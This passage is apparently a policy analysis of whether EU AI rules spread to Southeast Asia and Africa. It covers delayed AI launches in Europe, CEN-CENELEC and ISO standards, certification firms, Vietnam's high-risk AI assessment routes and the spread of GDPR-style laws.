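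Apple has twice withheld iPhone features from the EU. It held back several features of its 2024 software, citing the Digital Markets Act's rules on opening systems to competitors. Some arrived months later, and others were still missing in June 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*). On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals, including a plan to phase the feature in over 18 months (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). It gave no date for a European launch. Apple still planned to offer the assistant on Macs and Apple Watches in Europe, so it was willing to vary its products by device as well as by region. China faced a delay too (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones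 and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*).

In September 2026, Google blocked Gemini Spark, an AI service that runs errands on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave no reason. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it does not apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

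*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that 11% of them (about 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The GDPR caused most of the regulatory delays (Figueiredo, 2026). The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but they warned that enforcement of the Act could change this.

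The other 89% reached Europe without a delay. The companies may have found little in EU law that required them to change their models, or they may have built the models to suit Europe from the start and sold them everywhere. Release dates don't show which happened. Companies say they delay launches to be careful, but CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect them of doing it to make a political point.

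None of these companies publicly changed a product worldwide in response to a European obstacle. People outside Europe kept the original, while Europeans waited. So where the EU rule concerned a feature, the large suppliers acted like the Ho Chi Minh City firm with its review screen.

Companies' paperwork for EU rules has spread further than their product changes. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* found that companies offering language models still use the GDPR's vocabulary in their privacy policies. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, says some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services. It nevertheless predicts that the AI Act will become a global benchmark because running separate AI governance systems for each market is too complicated.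 This is plausible for internal procedures, but it does not mean the products will be the same everywhere.

The main exception is work on a general-purpose model itself, which reaches every customer who uses that model, including those outside Europe.

### Have exporters asked for EU-style rules?

No exporter in Southeast Asia or Africa is known to have asked its government for EU-style AI rules so that domestic competitors would have to pay for compliance too. The third premise therefore has no public evidence in either region, though companies may have made such requests in private or in local consultations that got little attention.

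Few exporters have paid for full compliance yet, so few have reason to ask for a law like the EU's that would impose the same cost on their rivals. A local firm with a separate European version has even less reason, because its domestic product does not meet the rules and the law would force the firm to upgrade or withdraw it. Only a firm like the Ho Chi Minh City company, with one version for all markets and local competitors that skip the testing, would clearly gain.

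The big foreign suppliers have different interests. Engler expected Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, to oppose laws elsewhere that conflicted with the AI Act, because it would then have to run LinkedIn in two different ways. But a country with no AI law creates no such conflict, so this motive gives suppliers no reason to prefer an EU-style law in Indonesia or Ghana to no law.

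## European and international technical standards

Technical standards could carry EU requirements abroad even if no exporter lobbies for them. A technical standard is a document in which experts agree how to make, test or manage something, and any company or government can buy a copy and use it. The AI Act leaves most of its practical detail to standards, so a parliament in Ghana or Indonesia that copied the Act's duties would need to find that detail elsewhere, and Europe is an obvious place to look.

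### From legal duty to standard

The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. For AI, they work through a joint committee, JTC 21, which drew on more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries, according to CEN-CENELEC (2025).

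JTC 21 writes a draft, and the national bodies put it out for public comment (the enquiry). They then normally hold a formal vote. After publication, the European Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard becomes a harmonised standard, which gives firms a presumption of conformity, only after this citation.

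The Act gives few details about which events a system must record or in what form. A logging standard, for example, can specify what the Manila firm with the CV screener should record. If the firm follows a cited standard, an authority has to start by assuming that its logs are good enough. The standard is voluntary, but if the firm doesn't follow it, the firm must show in some other way that its logs satisfy the law.

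According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an annex to the draft standard on quality management matches the standard's mandatory clauses to parts of the Act. A firm that follows this standard does not gain a presumption that its training data complies with the Act.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Providers of those models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption of conformity. So there is no European standard through which the EU's rules for the most powerful models could spread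 abroad.

### The state of the European standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and the delay helped to postpone the high-risk rules.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures that let them publish a draft without a formal vote if it did well at the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary, and said that JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The two organisations could therefore publish a standard with known problems.

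The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for AI providers. It went through a vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In October, more than three years after the request for standards, it was the only AI Act standard cited there.

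The table below pairs the main European standards with the closest international texts. It draws on the Danish list and on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | European standard | State in the second half of 2026 | Closest ISO/IEC text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October | 42001 |
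| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In public consultation | 23894 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Consultation until August | 24970 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | 12792 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | 42105 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Consultation until July | 27090 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Consultation expected from September | TS 12791 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Consultation expected from September | 5259 series |
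| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development | 42007 |

The postponed dates leave little time for further delay. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*. EN 18286 was cited about three months after it was published. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, three months before the rules for uses such as recruitment begin in December 2027. The bias and data standards matter most for a CV screener, and they were further behind. EN 18286 was cited a little under a year after its enquiry began, so a bias standard that entered its enquiry in September 2026 could be cited at about the same time as the logging standard. Another missed deadline could leave providers without the bias standard when the rules start.

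The delay has also limited what other countries could borrow. No standard written for the AI Act was finished when Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, so a foreign legislature could copy the Act's duty to manage risks but not a completed European standard for meeting it.

Outsiders also have little say in these texts, because only CEN and CENELEC's members vote on them, and those are all European or close neighbours of the EU. Even within Europe, people have complained that they cannot see enough of the process. One complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts in JTC 21, then went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission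 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An official in Nairobi would have the same difficulty finding out why a bias standard uses one measure of fairness rather than another.

### The international committee and ISO/IEC 42001

Two organisations based in Geneva, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), develop international standards. Their members are also national standards bodies, but from all over the world. Since 2017 they have had a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, whose secretariat is the American National Standards Institute, according to ISO. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was working on 35.

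SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. It belongs to the same family as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, which many exporters in Southeast Asia and Africa already know.

Suppose the hiring-software firm in Ho Chi Minh City wants a certificate. It first decides which parts of its business the system will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks and considers how its software could affect people. The standard has an annex of controls, such as documenting where data came from, and the firm records which it will apply and why it leaves out the others. An outside auditor checks that the firm has these procedures and follows them. If so, the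 firm receives a certificate that covers the organisation, or the part of it chosen at the start.

The auditor does not determine whether the CV screener scores women lower than men with the same experience. The firm could follow its procedure for testing bias every quarter, find a gap, record its decision to accept the gap and still pass the audit. Under the AI Act, the screener itself must meet requirements on data, accuracy and oversight before the firm can sell it in Munich. The presumption of conformity likewise applies to AI systems, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

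ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A biased screening tool that customers never complain about could therefore be a small risk to the firm's objectives but a large one to applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this gap by requiring the firm to assess effects on individuals and society, but the firm still decides how much harm it will tolerate.

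The Act's requirement for a quality management system, in Article 17, looks much like ISO/IEC 42001, and JTC 21 could have tried to use that international standard. It wrote EN 18286 instead. The contents list of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, shows why. The draft has a section of terms from the AI Act, and its main requirements begin with identifying the laws that apply and planning how to comply with them. A firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 might have excellent procedures but no plan for reporting a serious incident to a German authority.

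Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the organisation, so meeting it does not show that a product is safe. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks, with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging to follow. The firm in Ho Chi Minh City could reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 work to meet EN 18286, such as its internal audits and division of responsibilities, but it would still have to test the screener.

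### Who takes part and who adopts

Singapore is the clearest participant from either region. Its AI standards committee represents the country as a participating member of SC 42, with a vote and a duty to contribute. The committee also recommends which international AI standards Singapore should adopt, according to the page *Artificial Intelligence Technical Committee (AITC)* from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries. Singapore adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024, within about a year of its publication.

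Attendance at JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee for all of information technology, gives a rough idea of who else is active. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) lists 29 participating members at the May 2025 meeting in Singapore, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Ethiopia, Libya and Rwanda came as observers. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members at the meeting in São Paulo a year later. Ten were EU countries, and only Nigeria, Singapore and South Africa came from the two regions. Countries can join SC 42 separately, so these lists do not show who votes on AI standards. But they do suggest that most governments in both regions are not represented at JTC 1 meetings, and that attendance may depend on travel distance.

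There seems to be no tally of which countries in the two regions have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. National standards are normally voluntary, and a company in Lagos can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whether or not Nigeria has adopted the text. Adoption starts to matter when a ministry refers to the standard in a regulation or a public tender. On the four-level test, adoption alone gives a country some shared wording but no duties.

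The regional standards bodies mostly follow ISO too. ASEAN's Consultative Committee for Standards and Quality, founded in 1992, coordinates members' standards mainly by getting members to align them with texts from ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. If it takes up AI, an ISO text is the most likely starting point. The African Organisation for Standardisation, founded in 1977 and based in Nairobi, issues its own African Standards, which its members can choose to adopt. Its committees can base these on existing international or national texts, so a European standard could enter this way if an African member proposed it. A shared standard would help the African Continental Free Trade Area by letting firms sell a product in several countries without new tests, but only if national regulators relied on it.

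Some countries supplement ISO texts with their own guidance and testing tools. Kenya's standards bureau published a draft code of practice for AI applications in 2024, and Singapore has built a testing framework called AI Verify.

#### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore's IMDA launched AI Verify in 2022. A company runs software tests on its own model for fairness, robustness and explainability, and answers questions about its procedures. The questions are grouped under eleven principles, such as transparency and human oversight. The company then gets a report it can show to customers. AI Verify is voluntary and does not set a pass mark.

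Singapore has published documents called crosswalks that match AI Verify, item by item, to other frameworks. The 2023 crosswalk covers the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and the 2024 one covers ISO/IEC 42001. A Singaporean bank that has completed AI Verify can use them to see how much of the work for an ISO audit or an American customer it has already done.

In one respect AI Verify is closer to the AI Act than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it includes tests of the system itself. IMDA also says that AI Verify's principles are consistent with those of the EU. But agreement on a principle such as fairness does not settle how much bias is too much, and the two crosswalks map AI Verify to American and international texts rather than European ones. A mapping to the European harmonised standards would be hard to write while only one of them exists. When the rest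 are ready, Singapore could add one in a few months without changing its law, and its exporters would then know what else they had to do for Europe.

### Whether standards carry EU rules abroad

There is a reasonable case that European technical standards will help spread EU AI safety rules to Southeast Asia and Africa. A regulator with few technical staff can refer to a finished standard instead of writing its own rules, and European standards will be the only ones designed to turn the AI Act's requirements into checks. If a country has already copied the Act's wording, it would be natural to copy the standards too, and its exporters to the EU would need them anyway.

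World Trade Organization (WTO) rules favour international standards over European ones. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless they would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve its aim. If it follows them, its trading partners must presume that the regulation does not restrict trade unnecessarily. The agreement defines an international body as one open to all WTO members, which includes ISO but not CEN. A regulator in Jakarta therefore gets some legal protection by basing a rule on ISO/IEC 42001 that it would not get by using EN 18286.

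The EU lost a case under this rule in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species found mainly in European waters, although the international food standard let sellers use the name for related species if they added a qualifying word. Peru, which exports one of those species, brought the case.

Governments can still copy a European standard under the agreement. They can argue that the international standard does not protect people well enough, and developing countries may depart from international standards that do not suit their development, financial or trade needs. The rule covers goods, whereas a CV screener provided over the internet probably counts as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. The pressure to use ISO texts is therefore strongest for AI inside physical products, such as lifts and medical scanners.

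ISO standards are also more practical to adopt. ISO's members can adopt them as national standards, and most countries in both regions have a member body. A standards body outside Europe needs CEN's permission to do this with a European standard. The European standards are also expensive to buy. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the draft risk management standard from €173.40, and a regulator would need most of the set.

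A country can adopt a European standard without adopting the EU law it supports. BSI published EN 18286 as a British standard in July 2026 (BSI, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026), although the United Kingdom has left the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. BSI is still a member of CEN, whose members must give every European standard the status of a national one. No British company has to follow the standard unless it sells high-risk systems in the EU and chooses this way of complying.

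#### Getting European content into ISO texts

European requirements are more likely to reach Jakarta or Accra as part of an ISO standard. CEN and ISO have cooperated under the Vienna Agreement since 1991, and CENELEC and the IEC have a similar agreement. The European side can adopt an international text unchanged, the two sides can vote on one text in parallel, or a European draft can become an international one. For AI, the best-documented transfers so far have gone from ISO to Europe. JTC 21 has adopted international texts on bias and on machine-learning systems, according to the AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*. The same catalogue lists a European contribution to ISO/IEC 27090, on the security of AI systems, so some content also moves the other way.

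EU member states each have their own seat and vote at ISO, and ten of them at one meeting form a large bloc. But American and Chinese experts also take part, and ISO works by consensus. Europe's negotiators seem to know that they need support from elsewhere. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2025 and 2026. CEN-CENELEC (2026) presented the second visit as part of Europe's engagement with China on AI standards.

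A more basic obstacle is that JTC 21 writes its own standard when an international one does not meet the Act's requirements, as it did with quality management. The most distinctively European content therefore ends up in European standards, which have the least standing outside Europe. The content that European and international standards share is mostly what other countries had already accepted.

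Logging may be the best test of whether EU rules spread through international standards. SC 42 is writing ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging while JTC 21 works on its own logging standard. Records of what a system did are useful to almost any regulator and raise few arguments about values. If the two standards end up similar, a country that adopts the international one will have most of the AI Act's logging requirement without mentioning the EU. Bias is harder to standardize because a standard must settle which groups to protect and which differences in treatment are acceptable, and Malaysia, Uganda and Germany have different laws on both.

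## Testing and certification firms

Private testing and certification firms could also spread the AI Act's requirements abroad. European firms already examine toys, lifts and medical devices in Southeast Asia and Africa, and a government with few AI specialists could let them examine AI systems too. But the Act itself gives these firms little to do.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Most providers of Annex III systems, like the Manila firm with its CV screener, assess their own systems by comparing their quality management system and technical documentation with the Act's requirements. A regulator in Accra therefore has only the company's own statement to rely on, without an outside certificate.

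Biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need assessment by a notified body. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Only the quality management standard had been cited by October 2026, so a face recognition company could not yet take that route. Once the other standards are cited, it can, so certification firms' share of the work should shrink. These firms also lose some of the most sensitive cases, because a public supervisory authority assesses systems for police, migration or asylum authorities.

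Where a notified body is involved, it goes well beyond a management audit by examining the technical documentation for the particular AI system as well as the provider's quality management system. It can ask for the training data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's tests do not convince it. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which the body audits the provider.

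AI in regulated products is the larger source of work. Suppose a factory in Penang, Malaysia, makes a scanner that uses AI to find tumours. A notified body must already approve the scanner before it is sold in the EU, and the body's auditors visit the factory regularly. From August 2028 they will also have to check the Act's AI requirements, such as data quality and human oversight. This is probably the most direct way for European certifiers to apply the Act in Southeast Asian workplaces, but it affects only factories that export such products to Europe.

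An EU member state must designate each notified body separately for each law, after checking its expertise and independence. Member states had probably designated few bodies, if any, under the AI Act by late 2026. Many national authorities were not ready, and no provider will need a certificate before December 2027. Designation was also slow under the EU's current medical device regulation, which entered into force in May 2017. The first designation followed in January 2019, and the total took years to reach about fifty.

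### The firms

The best-known certifiers are old companies with broad businesses. Three are German: TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland grew out of associations that inspected steam boilers, and DEKRA began by inspecting vehicles. SGS is Swiss and Bureau Veritas is French. BSI, the British standards body, also has a certification business, and since Brexit it has run its EU notified body from the Netherlands.

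All six work in both regions, but to different extents. SGS and Bureau Veritas have the widest African networks, which they built largely by inspecting cargo, minerals and crops. TÜV SÜD runs its Southeast Asian business from Singapore, where it bought the testing company PSB in 2006. TÜV Rheinland has offices in most of the larger Southeast Asian economies and in South Africa. DEKRA is well known to South African motorists because it tests used cars.

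Testing and certification firms offer much the same AI services everywhere. They audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and sell training courses and "gap analyses" that compare a company's practices with the AI Act. The TÜV companies set up a joint venture in Berlin, the TÜV AI.Lab, to work out how to test AI systems against legal requirements. A bank in Lagos can buy a gap analysis without selling anything in Europe, but the result has no legal effect in Nigeria or Europe.

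A certifier also checks products against whichever rules its customer needs to meet, European or not. In 2005 Kenya began requiring many imports to be inspected before shipment, and SGS, Bureau Veritas and their British competitor Intertek were among the firms that checked them against Kenyan requirements.

*Vietnam's 2025-2026 Product Quality Reforms And What They Mean For Market Access* (Wen, 2026) shows the same business from the seller's side. Wen manages market access services in Asia for Nemko, a Norwegian testing company that earns money because Vietnam's product categories, declarations and labels differ from Europe's. The article guides manufacturers through these requirements.

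These firms could still spread some European practices. If Ghana required outside checks on AI and hired a TÜV company, the auditors would probably use checklists and test methods they had developed for Europe. But Ghana would have to pass that requirement itself before the firms could help apply it.

### What lets a certificate cross a border

A certificate is useful abroad only if people there have a reason to trust it, and accreditation provides part of that reason. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent. Accreditation bodies also check one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. Vietnam, Indonesia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Egypt all have bodies in this system. Two worldwide networks, ILAC for laboratories and the IAF for certifiers, ran the system until they merged at the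 start of 2026.

For AI, accreditation works best for management-system certificates. A company in Nairobi can show an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to a customer in Hamburg, who can assume the auditor was competent. But no government has to accept a certificate just because the certifier is accredited, and accreditation in Kenya does not make a Kenyan laboratory a notified body.

A notified body must be established under the law of an EU member state. It may use subsidiaries or subcontractors elsewhere if the provider agrees, so a TÜV office in Ho Chi Minh City could test a system while the notified body in Germany took responsibility and signed the certificate. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, an assessment body in a non-EU country can also do the work of a notified body if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements.

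The EU has mutual recognition agreements on product testing with a few rich economies, including Japan, Australia, Canada and the United States. It has none with a country in Southeast Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, and no existing agreement is known to cover AI systems. Even a new agreement might not spread EU rules very far, because each side usually accepts certificates from the other's assessors, who apply the importing country's rules. A Vietnamese laboratory would test exports to the EU against the AI Act, while products sold in Vietnam would stay under Vietnamese law. The laboratory's staff would learn how to do such tests, which could help the Vietnamese regulator later.

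The EU offers its neighbours a different kind of agreement, the Agreement on Conformity Assessment and Acceptance of Industrial Products (ACAA). The partner country first brings its law and institutions for a type of product into line with the EU's, and the two sides then accept each other's certificates for that product. The partner thus gains market access in exchange for adopting EU rules. Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and Tunisia are among the Mediterranean countries that could conclude an ACAA. But after some twenty years of preparation, the only one in force seems to be Israel's, which covers medicines, and none covers AI.

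ASEAN countries have mutual recognition arrangements for some products, such as electrical equipment, but not for AI. As of late 2026, no agreement makes a European AI certificate automatically valid in Southeast Asia or Africa, so each government has to decide whether to accept it.

### Two assessment routes in Vietnam

Vietnam is a useful test because its AI law requires conformity assessment and mentions foreign assessment results. The law's basic design looks similar to the EU's. In *Cơ chế đánh giá sự phù hợp đối với hệ thống AI*, Đào, Nguyễn and colleagues (2026), from Vietnam's Foreign Trade University, study the EU's assessment rules for lessons Vietnam could use.

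Article 13 in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news portal, requires a "registered or recognized" assessment organisation to certify high-risk systems on a special list before use. Providers of other high-risk systems can either assess the systems themselves or hire such an organisation.

The prime minister published the list of high-risk systems on 30 June 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that only systems on this list face the high-risk duties. The appendix in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) marks the route for each of the 46 systems, and counting the marks gives this result:

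| Sector | Provider may assess itself | Certification required | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Education | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Healthcare | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judicial proceedings | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All** | **40** | **6** | **46** |

Like the EU, Vietnam leaves most high-risk systems to their providers, but it draws the line in different places. A system that clears aircraft to land without a controller's approval is on the self-assessment route, although aviation law presumably adds its own checks. The six that need certification are:

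- a system that makes the final decision on who qualifies for ethnic policy benefits;
- one that stops or recovers benefits on suspicion of fraud;
- one that issues orders to distribute budget funds;
- one that classifies people by ethnicity or religion so that officials can take administrative measures;
- a surgical system that treats patients without a health worker confirming each adjustment;
- large-scale biometric identification for public-interest civil cases.

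The first four are government systems that would rarely have a European certificate. In the EU, providers assess welfare systems themselves, and sorting people by biometric data to deduce their ethnicity or religion is illegal. A notified body's certificate could therefore be relevant as a substitute for compulsory certification for two of the 46 systems, the surgical system and biometric identification.

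#### From an EU certificate to Hanoi

Suppose a company in Lyon sells software that identifies people in camera footage, and a notified body has certified it under the AI Act. A Vietnamese authority wants to use it in a public-interest lawsuit over illegal waste dumping at a river, to find out who was there.

The company starts by classifying its product under Vietnamese law, because its EU classification does not count. This use is on the high-risk list and needs certification. If the same software identified people at a railway station and triggered enforcement without an officer's check, it would also be high-risk, but the company could assess it itself. In an office building, it would probably not be on the list.

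Article 14 requires every foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a legal contact point in Vietnam. Where certification is mandatory, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The EU similarly requires foreign providers to appoint a representative. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) notes that Vietnam's implementing decree, Decree 142, does not clarify how the rule applies to AI services provided from abroad. The draft decree had included a broader contact rule that seemed to cover foreign providers whatever the risk of their systems, and BSA (2026), the software industry's trade association, had asked the government to drop it.

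The company then has to write a classification dossier. It can reuse much of the paperwork from Lyon, because Decree 142 accepts documentation that follows equivalent international standards. The decree does not normally require source code, model parameters or raw training data.

Then comes the certificate itself, and the company has three ways to deal with it.

A company that uses a European certifier can hire an assessor in Vietnam and start certification again there. LuatVietnam's *Law Amending and Supplementing a Number of Articles of the Law* (2025), a translation of the amended law on standards, lets foreign assessment organisations certify if they are established and operate in Vietnam, meet the technical conditions and register in a national database. A Vietnamese subsidiary of the company's European certifier might therefore be able to do the assessment, but it would need its own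 registration and would certify under Vietnamese law.

The company can also look for a Vietnamese assessor that has an agreement with the European one. *Quy định chi tiết việc ký kết, thực hiện các hiệp định* (2026), a circular from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, allows the Vietnamese assessor to use its partner's results. The assessor must still check that they are complete and suitable, and it is responsible for its own conclusion. This could avoid repeat tests, but the EU certificate would still not count as a Vietnamese one.

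Finally, a ministry can recognise the European certifier's results without any agreement with the EU. The ministry looks at the certifier's accreditation, technical ability and experience, and the standards it applied. If satisfied, it issues a decision naming the certifier and the products and standards covered. Recognition is normally based on accreditation within the international networks, though the standards law allows a ministry to make exceptions. The circular gives this power to the ministry responsible for the sector, and it is not obvious which ministry that would be for a system used in court.

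Wen expects unilateral recognition to reduce duplicate testing but says its effect will depend on future decisions. No ministry is known to have issued such a decision for AI. Vietnam does accept foreign test results for some other products. NIST (2025) keeps an English version of the list of technical regulations for which the ministry accepts test reports from recognised foreign bodies. Acceptance is limited to the regulations named there, so an AI certificate would need a similarly specific decision.

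The requirements in Vietnam's Article 14 overlap heavily with the EU's, including those on risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight. But face recognition can be less accurate for groups that were rare in its training data, so a test on mostly European faces is weak evidence of how often the software would misidentify people in Vietnam. A careful assessor in Hanoi would therefore look again at the company's certificate, accepting the documents on logging but asking for new accuracy tests.

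Once it has a valid assessment, the company must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the classification through a national online portal, which should return an identification code. It must also publish the assessment result there. The notification is a declaration, not a licence application. After launch, the company must repeat the assessment if the system changes significantly and report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours.

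Parts of this procedure did not exist when the rules started to apply. In May 2026, VCI Legal reported in *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess AI systems. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the portal had not opened, that the government had announced no other way to submit notifications, and that guidance on assessment methods was still pending. The company might therefore have been unable to hire an assessor, even with a European certificate and a Vietnamese customer.

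If the Lyon company's product were on the self-assessment route, its European certificate would help more, because nobody in Hanoi would need to recognise it. The company could use the test results and documents behind the certificate as evidence for its own assessment, appoint a contact point and file the notification. A company that had never used a notified body but had done its EU self-assessment properly could do the same.

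## How GDPR-style data protection laws spread

People who expected other countries to copy the AI Act mostly had the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. The EU adopted it in 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Organisations need a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data. They may collect only what they need for a stated purpose, must keep the data secure, and must report risky leaks to a regulator within 72 hours. People can see their data, correct it and sometimes have it deleted. Each member state has an independent regulator, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

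By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws of some kind (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted one since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and the rate since 2020 has been 5.4. In a companion survey, *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones. These counts include laws that the EU had little influence on.

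### The reward for copying

The GDPR lets personal data leave the EU only if the data stays protected. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data about as well as the EU does. Data can then flow there as if to another member state. According to the Commission's page *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes a decision, the EU's data protection regulators give a joint opinion, representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it.

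If an insurer in Hamburg wants a call centre in Nairobi to answer its customers, and there is no adequacy decision for Kenya, the two companies normally sign standard contractual clauses. In these clauses, written by the European Commission, the call centre promises to protect the data to European standards. Since a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the insurer must also check whether Kenyan law, for instance on police access, would prevent the call centre from keeping that promise. The call centre must repeat this process with every European client. A multinational can instead write binding corporate rules for its whole group, but a European regulator has to approve them. Bhatti (2026) reports in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* that some approvals take years.

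The clauses spread European rules on their own, but only to a limited extent. Whatever Kenyan law requires, the contract gives the call centre European duties towards the insurer's customers and no such duties towards Kenyans.

The European Commission has recognised sixteen countries and territories as having adequate data protection, including Japan, Argentina, Jersey, the Faroe Islands and, most recently, Brazil in January 2026. None is in Southeast Asia or Africa. Around 2010, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the Commission had academics examine the laws of Burkina Faso, Mauritius, Morocco and Tunisia, but it recognised none of them. No Southeast Asian government is known to have opened formal talks on recognition.

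Kenya is the only country in either region close to an EU adequacy decision. Its talks with the Commission began in May 2024 (CADE, *EU and Kenya expand digital partnership with connectivity and data investments*), and in November 2026 the two sides announced the end of the technical negotiations (Capital FM, *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*, 2026). Both still have to adopt their decisions, so the Hamburg insurer still needs its clauses. Brazil's formal procedure began in September 2025, about four months before adoption (Kanstinger, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, 2026). At that pace, Kenya could have its decision in the first half of 2027.

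#### Did the reward cause the copying?

Bhatti thinks GDPR-style laws spread largely because of the promise of an adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from the EU. In Bhatti's account, this promise presses countries with little bargaining power to adopt European rules, but the Commission then reserves adequacy for bigger trading partners. CEPA, which maps GDPR-style laws, says many governments adopt them because they share Europe's concerns about privacy and want to keep data flowing with Europe.

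The dates don't fit well with the theory that countries passed these laws to win EU recognition. Kenya passed its law in 2019, five years before its recognition talks began, and Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Nigeria and South Africa all legislated without any talks. Governments may still have hoped for recognition, and South Africa's law reformers discussed the EU's transfer rules while drafting the law. But by 2022 governments could see that hardly any country outside the rich world had won recognition. Indonesia's parliament passed its law that September, weeks after a hacker published large amounts of citizens' data, and the leak probably influenced it more than the EU did.

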